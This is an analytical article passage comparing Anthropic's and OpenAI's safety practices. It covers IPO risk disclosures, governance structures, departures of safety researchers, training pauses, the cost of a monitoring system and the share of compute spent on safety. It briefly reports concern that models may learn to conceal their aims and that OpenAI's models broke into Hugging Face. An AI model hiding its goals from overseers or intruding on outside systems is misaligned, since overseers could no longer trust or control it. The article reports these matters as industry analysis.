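Anthropic warns shareholders that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. It also warns that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, CBS News reports, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as they learn to conceal their aims.

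These warnings are honest, but they also offer legal protection. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that once regulators approve a company's disclosures, its liability for securities fraud is limited if disaster strikes. Investors still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had first expected. They may accept that safety will sometimes come first, or may not expect it to cost much.

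The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals comes from September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a slowdown and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. But it had plenty of reasons of its own after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Altman had also argued that AI companies could pace themselves safely, whereas Amodei wanted regulation.

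Anthropic's influence over lawmakers may not always make the law stricter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked AI bill that the company drafted. He thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

### OpenAI's turn towards products

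OpenAI faced the same pressures earlier. In July 2023 it created a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and said his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up his team too.

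OpenAI began as a non-profit, and from 2019 it limited what investors in its commercial arm could earn. In October 2025 it removed those limits and turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Its safety committee, chaired by Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, can stop a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on several of these protections before allowing the change.

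Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI therefore has an agreement that public officials can enforce. However, a scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. A paper discussed in the article considers Anthropic's structure the better model, but not because it has resolved the conflict between profit and mission. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* doubts that either company's structure is well equipped to ensure safety.

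In December 2025, after Google released a strong model, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT first. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and a personal assistant. These were all products, so the episode shows that OpenAI can reassign staff quickly, but not that it moved them off safety work.

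In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research, and that several senior people had left as a result. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied this and said that long-term research still used most of the company's computing power. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would settle the question. Even if the report was right, long-term research isn't the same as safety research, and much of it would have made AI more capable.

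In August 2026, about a month before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to internal tests after which OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

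OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, so if it covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the total bill would rise by about 5%. The company said it would not charge customers for this. However, OpenAI accepted this alignment tax after an embarrassing accident, and might not have done so before.

OpenAI had also filed for a listing, but on 12 September Altman said it would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Hindustan Times took this partly as a dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already suggested it would not be ready until 2027.

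Neither company's safety record fully matches its reputation. OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers and was slower to build its business around safety, but it is the only one of the two that publicly stopped some of its training. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, although it kept its safety researchers and refused the Pentagon.

### How much goes to safety

Neither company appears to publish how many people work on safety or how much it spends on them. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says the returns are unclear. It says it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, but not how it divides them, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

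Anthropic has published figures showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In research run by AI agents, the share was 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* wrongly presents these figures as the share of all the company's computing that goes to safety monitoring. The figures exclude the computing that serves customers, and they cover much more than monitoring.

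The true share could be somewhat higher. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a huge model, so 6% of the computing power might support considerably more than 6% of the researchers. But a company that defines safety work itself can include projects that a sceptic would leave out.

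*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of this went to research and development and the July week was typical, safety research would have used roughly $300 million of computing in those three months. That is less than 2% of the quarter's revenue and about ten times what LawZero had when it started. If only a quarter of the spending went to research and development, the figure would be about $150 million.

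OpenAI has published no share comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Its 20% figure is the extra cost of monitoring certain work. Its 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power was a plan for one team, and by Leike's account that team still faced shortages.

One week's figure can't show whether growth has raised or lowered the share. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, which suggests competition has some effect on how Anthropic now divides its computing power.

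Suppose safety's share of Anthropic's research computing stays at 6% while the total quadruples in a year, roughly the rate at which the company's whole computing bill has been growing. For every $60 million Anthropic spent on safety computing in the first year, it would spend $240 million in the second. This is a large gain for safety research, and Anthropic could not have paid for it without customers. The other 94% would grow from $940 million to $3.76 billion, and most of that makes AI more capable. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, with the same assumptions as before, quadrupling both kinds of computing halves the odds of avoiding a disaster if θ, the safety tax, is 2, but improves them by about 41% if θ is 0.5.
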